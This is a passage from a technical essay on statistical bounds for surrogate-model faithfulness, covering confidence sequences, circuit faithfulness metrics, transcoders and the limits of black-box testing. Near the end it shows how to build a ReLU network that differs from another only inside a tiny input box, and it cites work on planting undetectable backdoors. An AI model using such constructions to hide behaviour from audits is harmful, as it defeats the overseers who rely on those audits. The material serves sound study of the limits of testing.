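The middle rows require a value for ρ. The tester cannot estimate it from a clean audit, because all the outcomes are the same and there is no variance to divide between and within templates. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier audit or use the last row, which does not need it. The method in that row counts a template as a disagreement if any of its 25 prompts produces one. The share of prompts with disagreements cannot be larger than the share of templates with at least one, so the bound also holds for prompts, provided that the templates are independent draws. It is 25 times looser than the naive bound, but it is the only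 one of the four that a clean audit of templates justifies by itself.

Pairing every item on one list with every item on another inflates the count further. A hundred documents combined with a hundred questions make 10,000 inputs, but a single awkward document or question affects 100 of them. At most 100 pairs can be chosen so that no two share a document or question. If the tester picks those pairs without looking at the results, they support a bound of about 3%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has a similar design, pairing 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles for as many as 313,200 answers. When the analysis allowed for dependence between answers that shared a question or profile, the large effect of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not.

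The unit counted must also match the unit in the claim. Kaur points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The figures therefore support a bound on the rate per prompt, but not on the rate per response that users receive.

### Setting the sample size in advance

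Testers often check results as they arrive and stop once the results look good enough. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, point out that this pushes the error rate of ordinary confidence intervals above its stated level. Consider a tester who wants to certify a disagreement rate of at most 0.1% and recomputes the exact 95% bound after every input. The tester can stop after 2,995 inputs with no disagreements, after about 4,740 with one, after about 6,300 with two, and so on. If the true rate is just above 0.1%, the chance of a false certificate is 5% at the first stopping point and rises to about 12% by 10,000 inputs.

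Watching a run as it proceeds without disagreements does not invalidate the bound, provided the tester would have reported no bound after a disagreement. The reported bound is then too low only if the run has continued without disagreement for so long that the probability of this was below δ from the start. The extra 7% in the example comes entirely from continuing after a disagreement.

A tester who wants to keep testing can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to the interval being correct, with the same probability, at any stopping time chosen from the data. The simplest construction is another union bound, over sample sizes. Asiaee gives the nth look a share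 6/(π²n²) of δ, and these shares add up to one. For a clean run of 10,000 inputs, this schedule gives a bound of 0.22%. If the tester instead plans ten looks and gives each a tenth of δ, the bound is 0.053%.

Betting methods avoid most of this penalty. To test a candidate disagreement rate m, the tester simulates a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each input that the true rate is lower than m. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. The tester rejects every m for which the money reaches that amount. With one simple strategy, each agreement multiplies the money by 1 + m/2 and each disagreement roughly halves it. After 10,000 agreements, this gives a 95% bound of 0.060%, and a single disagreement raises it to only 0.074%. Both bounds hold regardless of how the tester decides when to stop.

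Asiaee tested a more flexible betting strategy on simplified versions of an MNIST network. The tests compared each version with the original while swapping some internal values between images. For a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, the betting strategy certified 90% fidelity after 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for the confidence sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality.

The tester may also use earlier results to choose new inputs, for example by trying inputs similar to one that produced a disagreement. The observed rate then no longer estimates p. Asiaee corrects for this by still drawing a fixed share of the tests from the original distribution and giving less weight to the kinds of test that the search over-represents. In the MNIST experiment, this raised the number of trials needed for certification from 64 to 131, though such searches are better at finding failures.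 Without such a correction, Kaur would count a hundred probes, each chosen in light of the last, as one trial.

### Reusing a held-out sample

A held-out sample stops being fresh once its results influence the surrogate. In the earlier audit with 50 disagreements among 10,000 inputs, the builder could add the network's labels for those 50 inputs to g as exceptions. A second run on the same sample would find no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate would still be about 0.5%. Developers rarely do this, but retraining a surrogate on its failures and testing it again on the same inputs has some of the same effect.

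Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much more often a bound fails because of selection alone. They compared recipes for solving mathematics problems with language models, varying features such as the prompt and the number of attempts. In each of thousands of random splits, they chose the recipe with the fewest errors on 150 problems, computed an ordinary upper limit on its error rate, and checked the limit against the remaining problems. The limit should have failed about 5% of the time, but it failed in 8.1% to 22.5% of splits, depending on the model and the set of recipes. For recipes fixed in advance, the average failure rate was 4.2% to 6.8%.

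Their own certificate, which allows for both selection and stopping at any time, held in all 12,000 selections, but it is much looser. With no errors on 1,024 problems and three recipes to choose from, it gives a limit of 2.1%, compared with 0.29% for one recipe and a planned sample size. Almost three quarters of the difference comes from allowing stopping at any time, and most of the rest comes from another term in the underlying PAC-Bayes bound. Choosing among three recipes adds only ln 3, or 1.1, to a numerator of about 22. They also proved that in the worst case any valid certificate must include a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes. The certificate covers only recipes declared in advance, and a new recipe needs fresh data.

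### False certificates among those issued

A procedure can meet all these conditions and still produce mostly false certificates, as in the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 surrogates. The guarantee limits only the share of all audits that end in a false certificate. Readers usually see only the audits that ended in a certificate. Among those, the probability of error is

Pr[false | certified] = Pr[false and certified] / Pr[certified] ≤ δ / Pr[certified].

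If δ is 0.05 and half of all audits end in a certificate, at most 10% of certificates are false. If only 5% of audits end in a certificate, every certificate could be false without violating the inequality.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured this in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from recorded behaviour. Their procedure selects recordings that look safe, then uses 200 labelled recordings to certify that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe, with δ = 0.1. If the evidence is too weak, it issues no certificate. For each simulated robot task, they redrew the labelled recordings 6,000 times and compared the certificates with the true labels.

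| Task | Certificates issued in 6,000 draws | Share of certificates that were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CarRun | 5,981 | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 3,891 | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,413 | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 283 | 100% |
| Ant | 25 | 100% |

The guarantee held for every task and sample size, with the procedure issuing a false certificate in at most 7.8% of draws, below the permitted 10%. But on PointGoal2 and Ant, even the safest-looking recordings were more than 25% unsafe, so a certificate could come only from a sample that happened to understate that rate.

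Haroon and Fleming also tried to estimate the certification rate from the same 200 labels, so that a user could calculate δ / Pr[certified] without repeating the draw. The resulting limit was correct in all 24 cases where at least a tenth of draws produced a certificate. In the 16 cases where certificates were rarer, which is where users most need the correction, the limit was too low 15 times because the estimated certification rate was several times the true rate.

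For surrogates, the equivalent information is the number of audits a developer ran and the number that ended without a certificate. A paper that reports one clean audit of 10,000 inputs usually gives neither number.

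## What counts as agreement

A valid certificate limits only the kind of difference that the tester measured. In the running example the tester compared labels, so the 0.03% bound limits how often the labels differ. The surrogate's confidence in a label could still be low wherever the network's is high. Papers on language models often compare something other than labels, and a surrogate that does well by one measure can do badly by another.

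### Labels, logits and divergences

A classifier or language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output, then converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two possible outputs, the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the odds.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appeared earlier as a comparison of two coins, also works for any number of outputs. Write f(y|x) and g(y|x) for the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to output y on input x. The divergence on that input is

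KL = Σ f(y|x) ln( f(y|x) / g(y|x) ), summed over all outputs y.

The divergence between the network's output probabilities and the surrogate's is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when the surrogate gives very little probability to an output that is likely under the network.

These measures can disagree even with only two possible answers:

| Network | Surrogate | Same label? | Gap between logit differences | KL |
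| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% / 1% | 51% / 49% | yes | 4.6 | 0.62 |
| 51% / 49% | 49% / 51% | no | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 99.999% / 0.001% | yes | 4.6 | 0.004 |

Comparing labels would show a disagreement only in the middle row, where the two models' outputs are almost identical. The logit difference is equally large in the top and bottom rows, but the KL divergence is about 170 times larger in the top row. The right measure depends on how the output is used. Only the middle row matters for a mail filter that acts on the label alone, while the top row matters most for a program that generates text by sampling from the probabilities.

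Once the tester fixes a tolerance, such as a KL of 0.1, any of these measures defines a disagreement set E, and the binomial bounds apply to E. But many papers report an average instead.

### Averages in which errors cancel

The standard test case for circuits is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers take the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, and average this difference over many prompts. Write m̄(M) for the full model's average, m̄(C) for the circuit's, and m̄(∅) for the average when every component is switched off. The normalised faithfulness score is

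F = (m̄(C) − m̄(∅)) / (m̄(M) − m̄(∅)).

A score of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same average. Here are four invented prompts, with m̄(∅) equal to zero:

| Prompt | Network's logit difference | Circuit's | Error | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 | 0.39 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 0.26 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

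The circuit gets a perfect score of 1, although its output is never within 1.5 of the network's. On the fourth prompt, the network chooses the wrong name and the circuit chooses the right one. The KL column shows the mismatch because KL is never negative, so its values cannot cancel across prompts.

Some papers divide the circuit's difference by the network's on each prompt and then average the ratios. In the example the ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 and −0.5, and their average is also 1. *The Validation Gap* (2025) used such a score to find circuits for arithmetic, adding connections until the score was between 99% and 101%. This kind of search can stop at a circuit whose errors cancel. Ratios also become extreme on prompts where the network's difference is close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls this an artifact of the metric rather than a major defect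 in the circuit.

Measuring the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging fixes this. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness this way, and the discrepancy can be the absolute difference, the squared difference or the KL divergence. In the example, the average absolute difference is 2, as large as the network's average.

F can also exceed 1, so it is not a percentage of behaviour explained. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48, which means the circuit's preference between two readings of a sentence was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's.

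*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like the fourth prompt in a well-known circuit. Researchers had identified by hand 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for indirect objects. With the other heads held at their average values, the circuit scored F = 0.956. It made the same choice as GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those that GPT-2 got wrong.

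Counting matching labels would hardly have revealed this, because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes on this task. It made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts in a separate test set. A surrogate that always gave the correct name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of those prompts and reproduce none of its errors. Agreement on the errors is the relevant figure for anyone using the circuit to find out why GPT-2 fails.

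Some of the gap may come from close calls, where a small change in the logits could reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers. Several gaps on other tasks shrank, but those for indirect objects remained. When they restored selected heads missing from the circuit, the share of errors it reproduced in the separate test set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

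The score also depends on what replaces the missing components. Using values from a different prompt instead of averages lowered the same circuit's F to 0.644 but raised the share of errors it reproduced to 40.6%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. A circuit can't compute an output until the rest of the network is specified, so the replacement values are part of the definition of g, and a score reported without them doesn't identify the surrogate tested.

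### Why a mean needs a ceiling and a percentile does not

Averaging KL avoids cancellation but creates a statistical problem because KL has no maximum. If the network assigns an output probability 1 and the surrogate assigns it e^(−50), the KL is 50. If the surrogate assigns it 0, the KL is infinite.

Suppose a tester measures a KL of zero on all 10,000 sampled inputs and wants an upper bound u on the average KL over D. A surrogate could match the network except on one input in a million, where the KL is a large number M. The sample has a 99% chance of containing none of these inputs, but the true average KL is M divided by a million. Any u the tester reports is too low for this surrogate if M is more than a million times u.

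This argument does not apply to the label-based bound, because a rare disagreement can add no more than its own probability to the disagreement rate. With an unbounded measure, a rare input can add any amount to the average. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) explains that changing much less than a 1/n share of the distribution can move the mean without being detectable in n samples. Bahadur and Savage proved the underlying theorem in 1956. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it, a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution must have infinite expected length.

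KL is never negative, but this helps only a little. It allows a lower bound on the average, because a non-negative quantity is rarely many times larger than its mean. It does not give an upper bound, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that the classical bounds, including Hoeffding's, all assume more than non-negativity.

The usual solution is to assume that all values lie in a known finite interval, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) explains. With a surrogate, the tester can make this assumption true. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the tester changes the surrogate so that 1% of its probability is spread evenly over all of them, every token has a probability of at least 0.01/50,257, and the KL is at most ln(50,257/0.01), or 15.4. With 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence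 that the true average KL is at most 0.19 above the observed average. This bound applies to the altered surrogate, so the tester should use that version.

Bounding a percentile of the KL requires no such ceiling, because it matters only whether each input's KL is above a given threshold, not how far above. This is again a counting problem, so the binomial distribution applies, and the same method works for any measure of discrepancy.

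Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, state the result as follows. Let x(p) be the true p-th percentile of the discrepancy, with p written as a fraction. Draw n independent inputs, sort their discrepancies from smallest to largest, and take the one at position r = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. The probability that this value is at least x(p) is

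Pr[Binomial(n, p) ≤ r − 1].

The reason is that the r-th smallest value can fall below x(p) only if at least r of the n inputs have discrepancies below x(p). Each input does so with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. Two rows of their table show how many inputs this takes for 95% confidence:

| Percentile | Safety margin ε | Inputs, exact | Inputs, Chernoff | Inputs, Hoeffding |
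| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95th | 0.04 | 59 | 122 | 937 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |

With 59 inputs, r is also 59, so the bound on the 95th percentile is the largest discrepancy in the sample. This is the zero-disagreement bound with the largest observed value as the tolerance. In an audit of 10,000 inputs, at most 0.03% of inputs from D have a KL above the largest one observed, with 95% confidence. The 84th largest value is an upper bound on the 99th percentile at the same confidence.

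A bound on the 99th percentile of the discrepancy doesn't limit how large the discrepancy can be on the remaining 1% of inputs. A tester worried about rare but severe differences should therefore choose a higher percentile, which requires more samples.

### Three circuits and their worst inputs

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used percentiles to test three published circuits that other researchers had judged mainly by averages. The first was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, the greater-than circuit in the same model, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

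For each task, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 "corrupted" ones, which supplied the values for components outside the circuit. They ran every combination, a million pairs per task, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The pairs were not independent, since each prompt appeared in 1,000 of them, so they suggested treating the pairs as only 1,000 samples. Under that assumption, the 99.5th percentile of the measured values was an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence.

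Free pairing was a harder test of the circuits than the original pairing, in which the corrupted prompt differed from the ordinary one only in certain details, such as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore also tested the circuits on a million independently drawn pairs matched in the original way.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
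| Indirect object | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Indirect object | original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The original pairing reduced the indirect-object circuit's mean from 5.15 to 0.59, but its worst case was still 15 standard deviations above the mean, which no one could have inferred from the mean alone.

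The inputs on which the circuit did worst looked harmless. With free pairing, the largest divergence came from "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 continued with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". When the network is nearly certain, a KL of 14.64 means the circuit gave the right name a probability of roughly one in two million. With the original pairing, the circuit often repeated the giver's name on its worst inputs.

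Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved romantic objects, and suggested that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this. Six mention a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the remaining four of the ten mention a basketball. The breakdown of all million pairs by object is better evidence, because it shows that the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" in the highest percentiles. The data contained only eight objects, so they don't show how the circuit would handle others.

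The greater-than circuit's most likely answer matched GPT-2's even in all ten of its worst pairs with free pairing. Its worst cases arose from combining a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt ending in 01, which allows almost any.

This circuit's results also give a real example of how differently KL and label agreement can behave. On the 1694 prompt, the KL was 5.31, the largest for this circuit, but both models chose 95. With the original pairing, the largest KL was 0.60, on a prompt about sanctions that began in 1520, where GPT-2 chose 30 and the circuit chose 21. All three answers are valid, so a tester who scored correctness would have found nothing wrong on either prompt.

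### Reconstructing a layer and replacing it

Researchers use another measure for replacement models because they train transcoders to imitate the output of a layer rather than of the whole network. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the transcoder's average squared error divided by the variance of the layer's output. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and always predicting the average output gives an FVU of 1.

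A transcoder with a low FVU can still change the network's behavior when it is put in place. Suppose that 99% of the variance in a layer's output lies in directions that later layers ignore, and the other 1% determines the answer. A transcoder that reproduces only the 99% has an FVU of 0.01, but it leaves the network unable to answer. Reproducing only the 1% would leave every answer unchanged, despite an FVU of 0.99.

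The October 2026 comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski is a real case of this kind. Neurons with a learned correction beat transcoders on KL but had a substantially higher FVU. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the most active neurons alone did poorly on both measures, with an FVU above 1, so the advantage in KL depended on the correction. Adding more terms to the correction improved FVU but not KL. The same pattern appeared in other models.

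The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections partly to reduce KL, whereas transcoders are usually trained for reconstruction and sparsity. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from training on the measure used in the test. But the result shows that better reconstruction does not necessarily make a better replacement, so claims about the network's outputs should rest on measurements of those outputs.

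Errors can also build up when transcoders replace several layers at once, because each layer then receives slightly wrong inputs from the one before. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders that explained on average 85% to 95% of the variance in each layer of an image model. These worked as replacements mainly in the later layers, or when they replaced only the processing of the summary token.

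### Error terms

A local replacement model, as described earlier, avoids this build-up on its one prompt by adding back the error that each transcoder makes there. If h is the input to an MLP layer on that prompt, MLP(h) the layer's true output, and T(h) the transcoder's, the error is

e = MLP(h) − T(h).

The replaced layer then outputs T(h) + e, which equals MLP(h). The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original network, so its stored error is correct for that input, and the same holds for each layer up to the output. The builder also freezes the attention patterns and some normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.

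This argument doesn't require T to approximate the MLP well. A transcoder that always outputs zero would have e = MLP(h), and the local model would still reproduce the network perfectly. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses the same construction for an image-generation model, and the output on the given input again stays the same by design.

The share of the computation that passes through the error terms is more informative. The replacement score of Ameisen and colleagues measures how much of the influence on the output comes from the input text through readable features, rather than from error terms. On one example prompt, their cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, scored 0.61 and ordinary transcoders scored 0.37, although both local models matched the network's output exactly. On another prompt, a scrambled request for malware, almost everything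 at the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace why the network refused, even though the local model reproduced the refusal.

A fair test needs a situation for which nobody has computed the errors in advance. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to internal values in the local model and the network, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

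### Same outputs, different mechanism

That test compares how the two models work, which their outputs on ordinary inputs may not reveal. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and the list doesn't show which one was used. The linear surrogate that Eshbaugh fitted to the insurance network has no hidden layers, so it cannot describe the intermediate steps in the network's two hidden layers, however closely the two models' predictions match.

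Eshbaugh was concerned with accuracy rather than mechanism. In a second experiment, on California house prices, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of roughly 0.65 both in districts with middle incomes and in those with the highest incomes. But its predictions of the actual prices were clearly worse than the network's in the middle-income districts and better in the highest-income ones, a difference the fidelity scores did not reflect.

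The clearest example for mechanisms comes from a network with only 16 possible input combinations, few enough to check them all. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes this two-layer network, whose weights were set by hand. The network takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes both whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The first layer makes these two comparisons, and a single neuron in the second layer checks that both are true.

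Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network, and it reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 inputs. But when the penalty on active features was strong enough, the transcoder used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Lange and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which penalizes each additional active feature but adds almost no penalty when a feature that is already active also writes to a later layer.

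The test covered every input, so a larger audit would not have helped. Matching the network's output on all of them was still compatible with a wrong account of how the network reached its answers.

Olah produced a similar failure within a single layer. The network computed absolute values, and one data point made up 5% of the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this point, although the network processed it like any other. Penalising differences in how the transcoder and the network responded to small input changes largely removed the feature. Olah also notes that a transcoder has much less room to use a different method if it has to match the network after every layer. The cross-layer transcoder had more room because its features could skip a layer.

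With ordinary surrogates, many models can pass the same audit. Suppose a network approves invoices, and the invoices in D that are in euros are exactly those from German suppliers. One decision tree tests whether an invoice is in euros, and another tests whether the supplier is German. If either tree matches the network on all 10,000 inputs, so does the other, and both get the 0.03% bound. The audit cannot show which property the network uses, or whether it uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and distinguishes two causes. Input-output data may be too limited to single out one explanation, as with the invoices. Or the network may contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so that experiments on its components support several incompatible explanations.

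For some purposes, none of this matters. A company that replaces a language model with a 4-bit copy needs the copy to give the same answers, and the bounds of Bazinet and colleagues address that need. When Frosst and Hinton's tree replaces the network, the decisions people trace are the tree's own. A commenter on the post by Lange and colleagues went further, arguing that an unfaithful mechanism is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new kinds of input. Lange and colleagues replied that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly but use different methods, so their circuits would still differ.

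The commenter is right that such a difference is harmless to someone who only wants products. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires an explanation to declare which questions it answers. Those questions can include what happens when someone alters the network, and many people study circuits to find that out. An engineer who relied on the transcoder in the toy example would conclude that the second layer computes nothing of its own, and might remove its neuron. The network would then output "false" for all 16 inputs, including the four whose answer is "true".

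## Why no number of queries proves agreement everywhere

The toy network with four binary inputs was small enough to test completely, but most networks have far too many possible inputs for that. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images with 784 pixels (the size of an MNIST digit) and 256 brightness levels, so any feasible test leaves nearly all of them untried. Even if f and g agree on every input tested, they could still differ on the others.

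### Two networks with the same answers

A query is an input on which the tester runs both models. The argument that no finite number of queries can prove the models agree everywhere has three premises.

1. The tester knows only what f and g output on a finite set Q of inputs.
2. At least one possible input, x*, lies outside Q.
3. There is another network, f′, that gives the same output as f on every input in Q and a different output on x*.

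Suppose someone had replaced f with f′ before the test. The tester would have seen the same answers. *TamperNN* (2019), a paper on detecting changes to deployed networks, calls two such networks indistinguishable with regard to Q. But g can't equal both networks everywhere, because they differ on x*. A tester who concludes from these answers that g agrees with the target network everywhere would reach the same conclusion in both cases and be wrong in at least one. Further queries enlarge Q, but the argument still applies as long as some f′ matches f on all of Q and differs from it on an input outside Q.

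Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, prove a general version for any system that a tester can observe only through its inputs and outputs. A single observation can refute a requirement that forbids some behaviour, such as ever answering differently from g, but no set of tests can verify it. This makes precise Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The proof holds for any number of inputs, because a system in their theory may answer the same input differently the next time. If the tester also assumes that the network is deterministic, trying every input is enough. That assumption is why the test on 16 inputs was conclusive about the toy network's outputs.

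### Random, grid and adaptive queries

The argument makes no use of how the tester chose Q. A random sample, once drawn, is a finite set like any other.

A regular grid of queries reaches every large part of the input space but still leaves gaps between its points. Suppose the network takes ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the tester tries every combination of the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. That takes 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, queries. None of them has a coordinate between 0.41 and 0.49, so f′ can match f on every query and still differ from it wherever all ten coordinates lie in that range. A finer grid makes the gaps smaller but does not close them, unless the inputs take only finitely many values and the grid includes them all.

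An adaptive tester uses each answer to choose the next query. Suppose such a tester runs on f, and f′ agrees with f on every query it makes. When the same tester runs on f′, its first query is the same as before, because there are no earlier answers to influence it. That query gets the same answer, so the second query is also the same, and so on until the tester has produced the same record for f′ as for f.

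That argument chooses f′ after seeing the queries, which is unfair to a tester who makes random choices along the way. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, closes this gap by placing the disagreement set E at random before the test, in such a way that each input has probability ε of belonging to it. Until a query lands in E, every answer is the one f would have given, so the answers reveal nothing about where E is. Each new query therefore has probability ε of landing in E, and m queries find it with probability at most

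mε,

however the tester chooses them. Since this holds on average over the placements, there must be at least one fixed placement that the tester misses with probability 1 − mε or more.

With 10,000 queries and an ε of one in a million, an adaptive tester finds E with probability at most 1%, while independent random queries find a set of that size with probability 0.995%. Here, adaptive planning helps only by avoiding repeated queries. Adaptive testing is often much better in practice because real disagreements tend to cluster or leave traces nearby, but a tester who relies on such patterns is assuming they exist.

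### Building the second network from ReLUs

So far we have only assumed that f′ exists. Jagielski and colleagues show how to build it from ordinary ReLU units, giving a real network that matches f on all the queries and differs elsewhere. The construction is needed because a network of fixed size cannot compute every function, so assuming f′ exists might otherwise be wrong.

The first step is a function of a single input that is zero everywhere except on a chosen interval from a to b. Let c be the midpoint of the interval. Three ReLUs are enough:

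T(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − b).

Below a, all three terms are zero. Between a and c, only the first term is active, so T equals x − a. Between c and b, the second term subtracts twice as fast as the first adds, so T equals b − x, which falls to zero at b. Beyond b, the third term cancels the remaining slope, and T stays at zero. T is therefore a triangular bump of height (b − a)/2, and dividing it by this height gives a bump B(x) with a peak of 1.

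The next step combines k of these bumps, one for each of k inputs, in a second layer with a single ReLU:

F(x) = ReLU(B₁(x₁) + … + B_k(x_k) − (k − 1)).

No bump is ever higher than 1. If even one of the k inputs is outside its interval, its bump is zero, the sum is at most k − 1, and F is zero. F can be positive only when all k inputs are inside their intervals at once, which confines it to a small box. (The published proof divides each bump by b − a instead of half of that. The peaks are then only 1/2, and F is zero everywhere once k is 2 or more. Dividing by half the width repairs the proof.)

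Suppose two pixels have whole-number brightness and both are given the interval from 99 to 101. When both pixels are at 100, F = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. When one is at 100 and the other at 99, F = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The network's output is nonzero for only one of the 65,536 combinations of brightness values.

The network f′ is f with a large multiple of F added to the score for one label, such as "cat". Outside the box the two networks have exactly the same scores, and inside it f′ outputs "cat" whatever f outputs. If f already has at least two hidden layers, the change adds 3k units to the first, one to the second, and one to each later layer to carry the value to the output.

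With p possible values per input, the chosen k inputs have p^k combinations, and a separate network can be built around each. Suppose a tester knows that the target is one of these p^k networks and wants to find out which. A query that returns zero rules out only the network whose box contains that query, so after n such answers, at least p^k − n networks remain. This gives the theorem of Jagielski and colleagues that some networks of width 3k and depth 2 take on the order of p^k queries to copy exactly. The theorem holds even when the tester sees raw scores instead of just labels, because F is exactly zero outside the box.

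For images with 256 brightness levels, the numbers grow as follows.

| Pixels used (k) | ReLUs in the first layer | Boxes (256^k) | Probability that a million random queries hit a given box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 256 | nearly 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 65,536 | nearly 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 16.8 million | 0.058 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.3 billion | 0.00023 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

For k = 10, the network has only 31 ReLUs, but it requires trying all the boxes, which would take about 38 billion years at a million queries a second.

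The last column assumes that every combination of pixel values is equally likely, which is not true of photographs or digits. In MNIST, ten pixels near the corners are nearly always black, so a box placed there at zero brightness would contain almost every image. However, the boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 under any distribution D, and at least one of the 1.2 × 10²⁴ boxes has a probability of at most 1/(1.2 × 10²⁴). For any D, there is therefore an f′ that an audit of 10,000 inputs would distinguish from f with a probability below 10⁻²⁰.

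In the running example, suppose g is a perfect copy of f but the target is f′. The tester almost certainly finds no disagreements, and the 0.03% bound is true. Yet with k = 10, the disagreement set contains about 10¹⁸⁶⁴ images, and changing ten pixels is enough to move any image into it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can alter any classifier so that no efficient tester that can query both versions can find an input on which they differ.

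All of these results concern testers who see only outputs. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies what a tester can learn by reading a sample of the weights instead. Its test checks whether a simple ReLU network always outputs zero, and the number of weights it reads does not grow with the size of the network. The paper also constructs a network on which trying random inputs works poorly, although reading the weights would expose it. But the test only has to reject networks that are far from the zero function, so a network like F, which is non-zero on a tiny share of inputs, may pass.

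### Linear regions and query budgets

Counting the pieces of a network's function shows more intuitively how little a set of queries covers. At any given input, each ReLU is either on (giving a positive output) or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share one pattern of on and off units. The bump T has four linear regions: below a, from a to the midpoint, from the midpoint to b, and above b.

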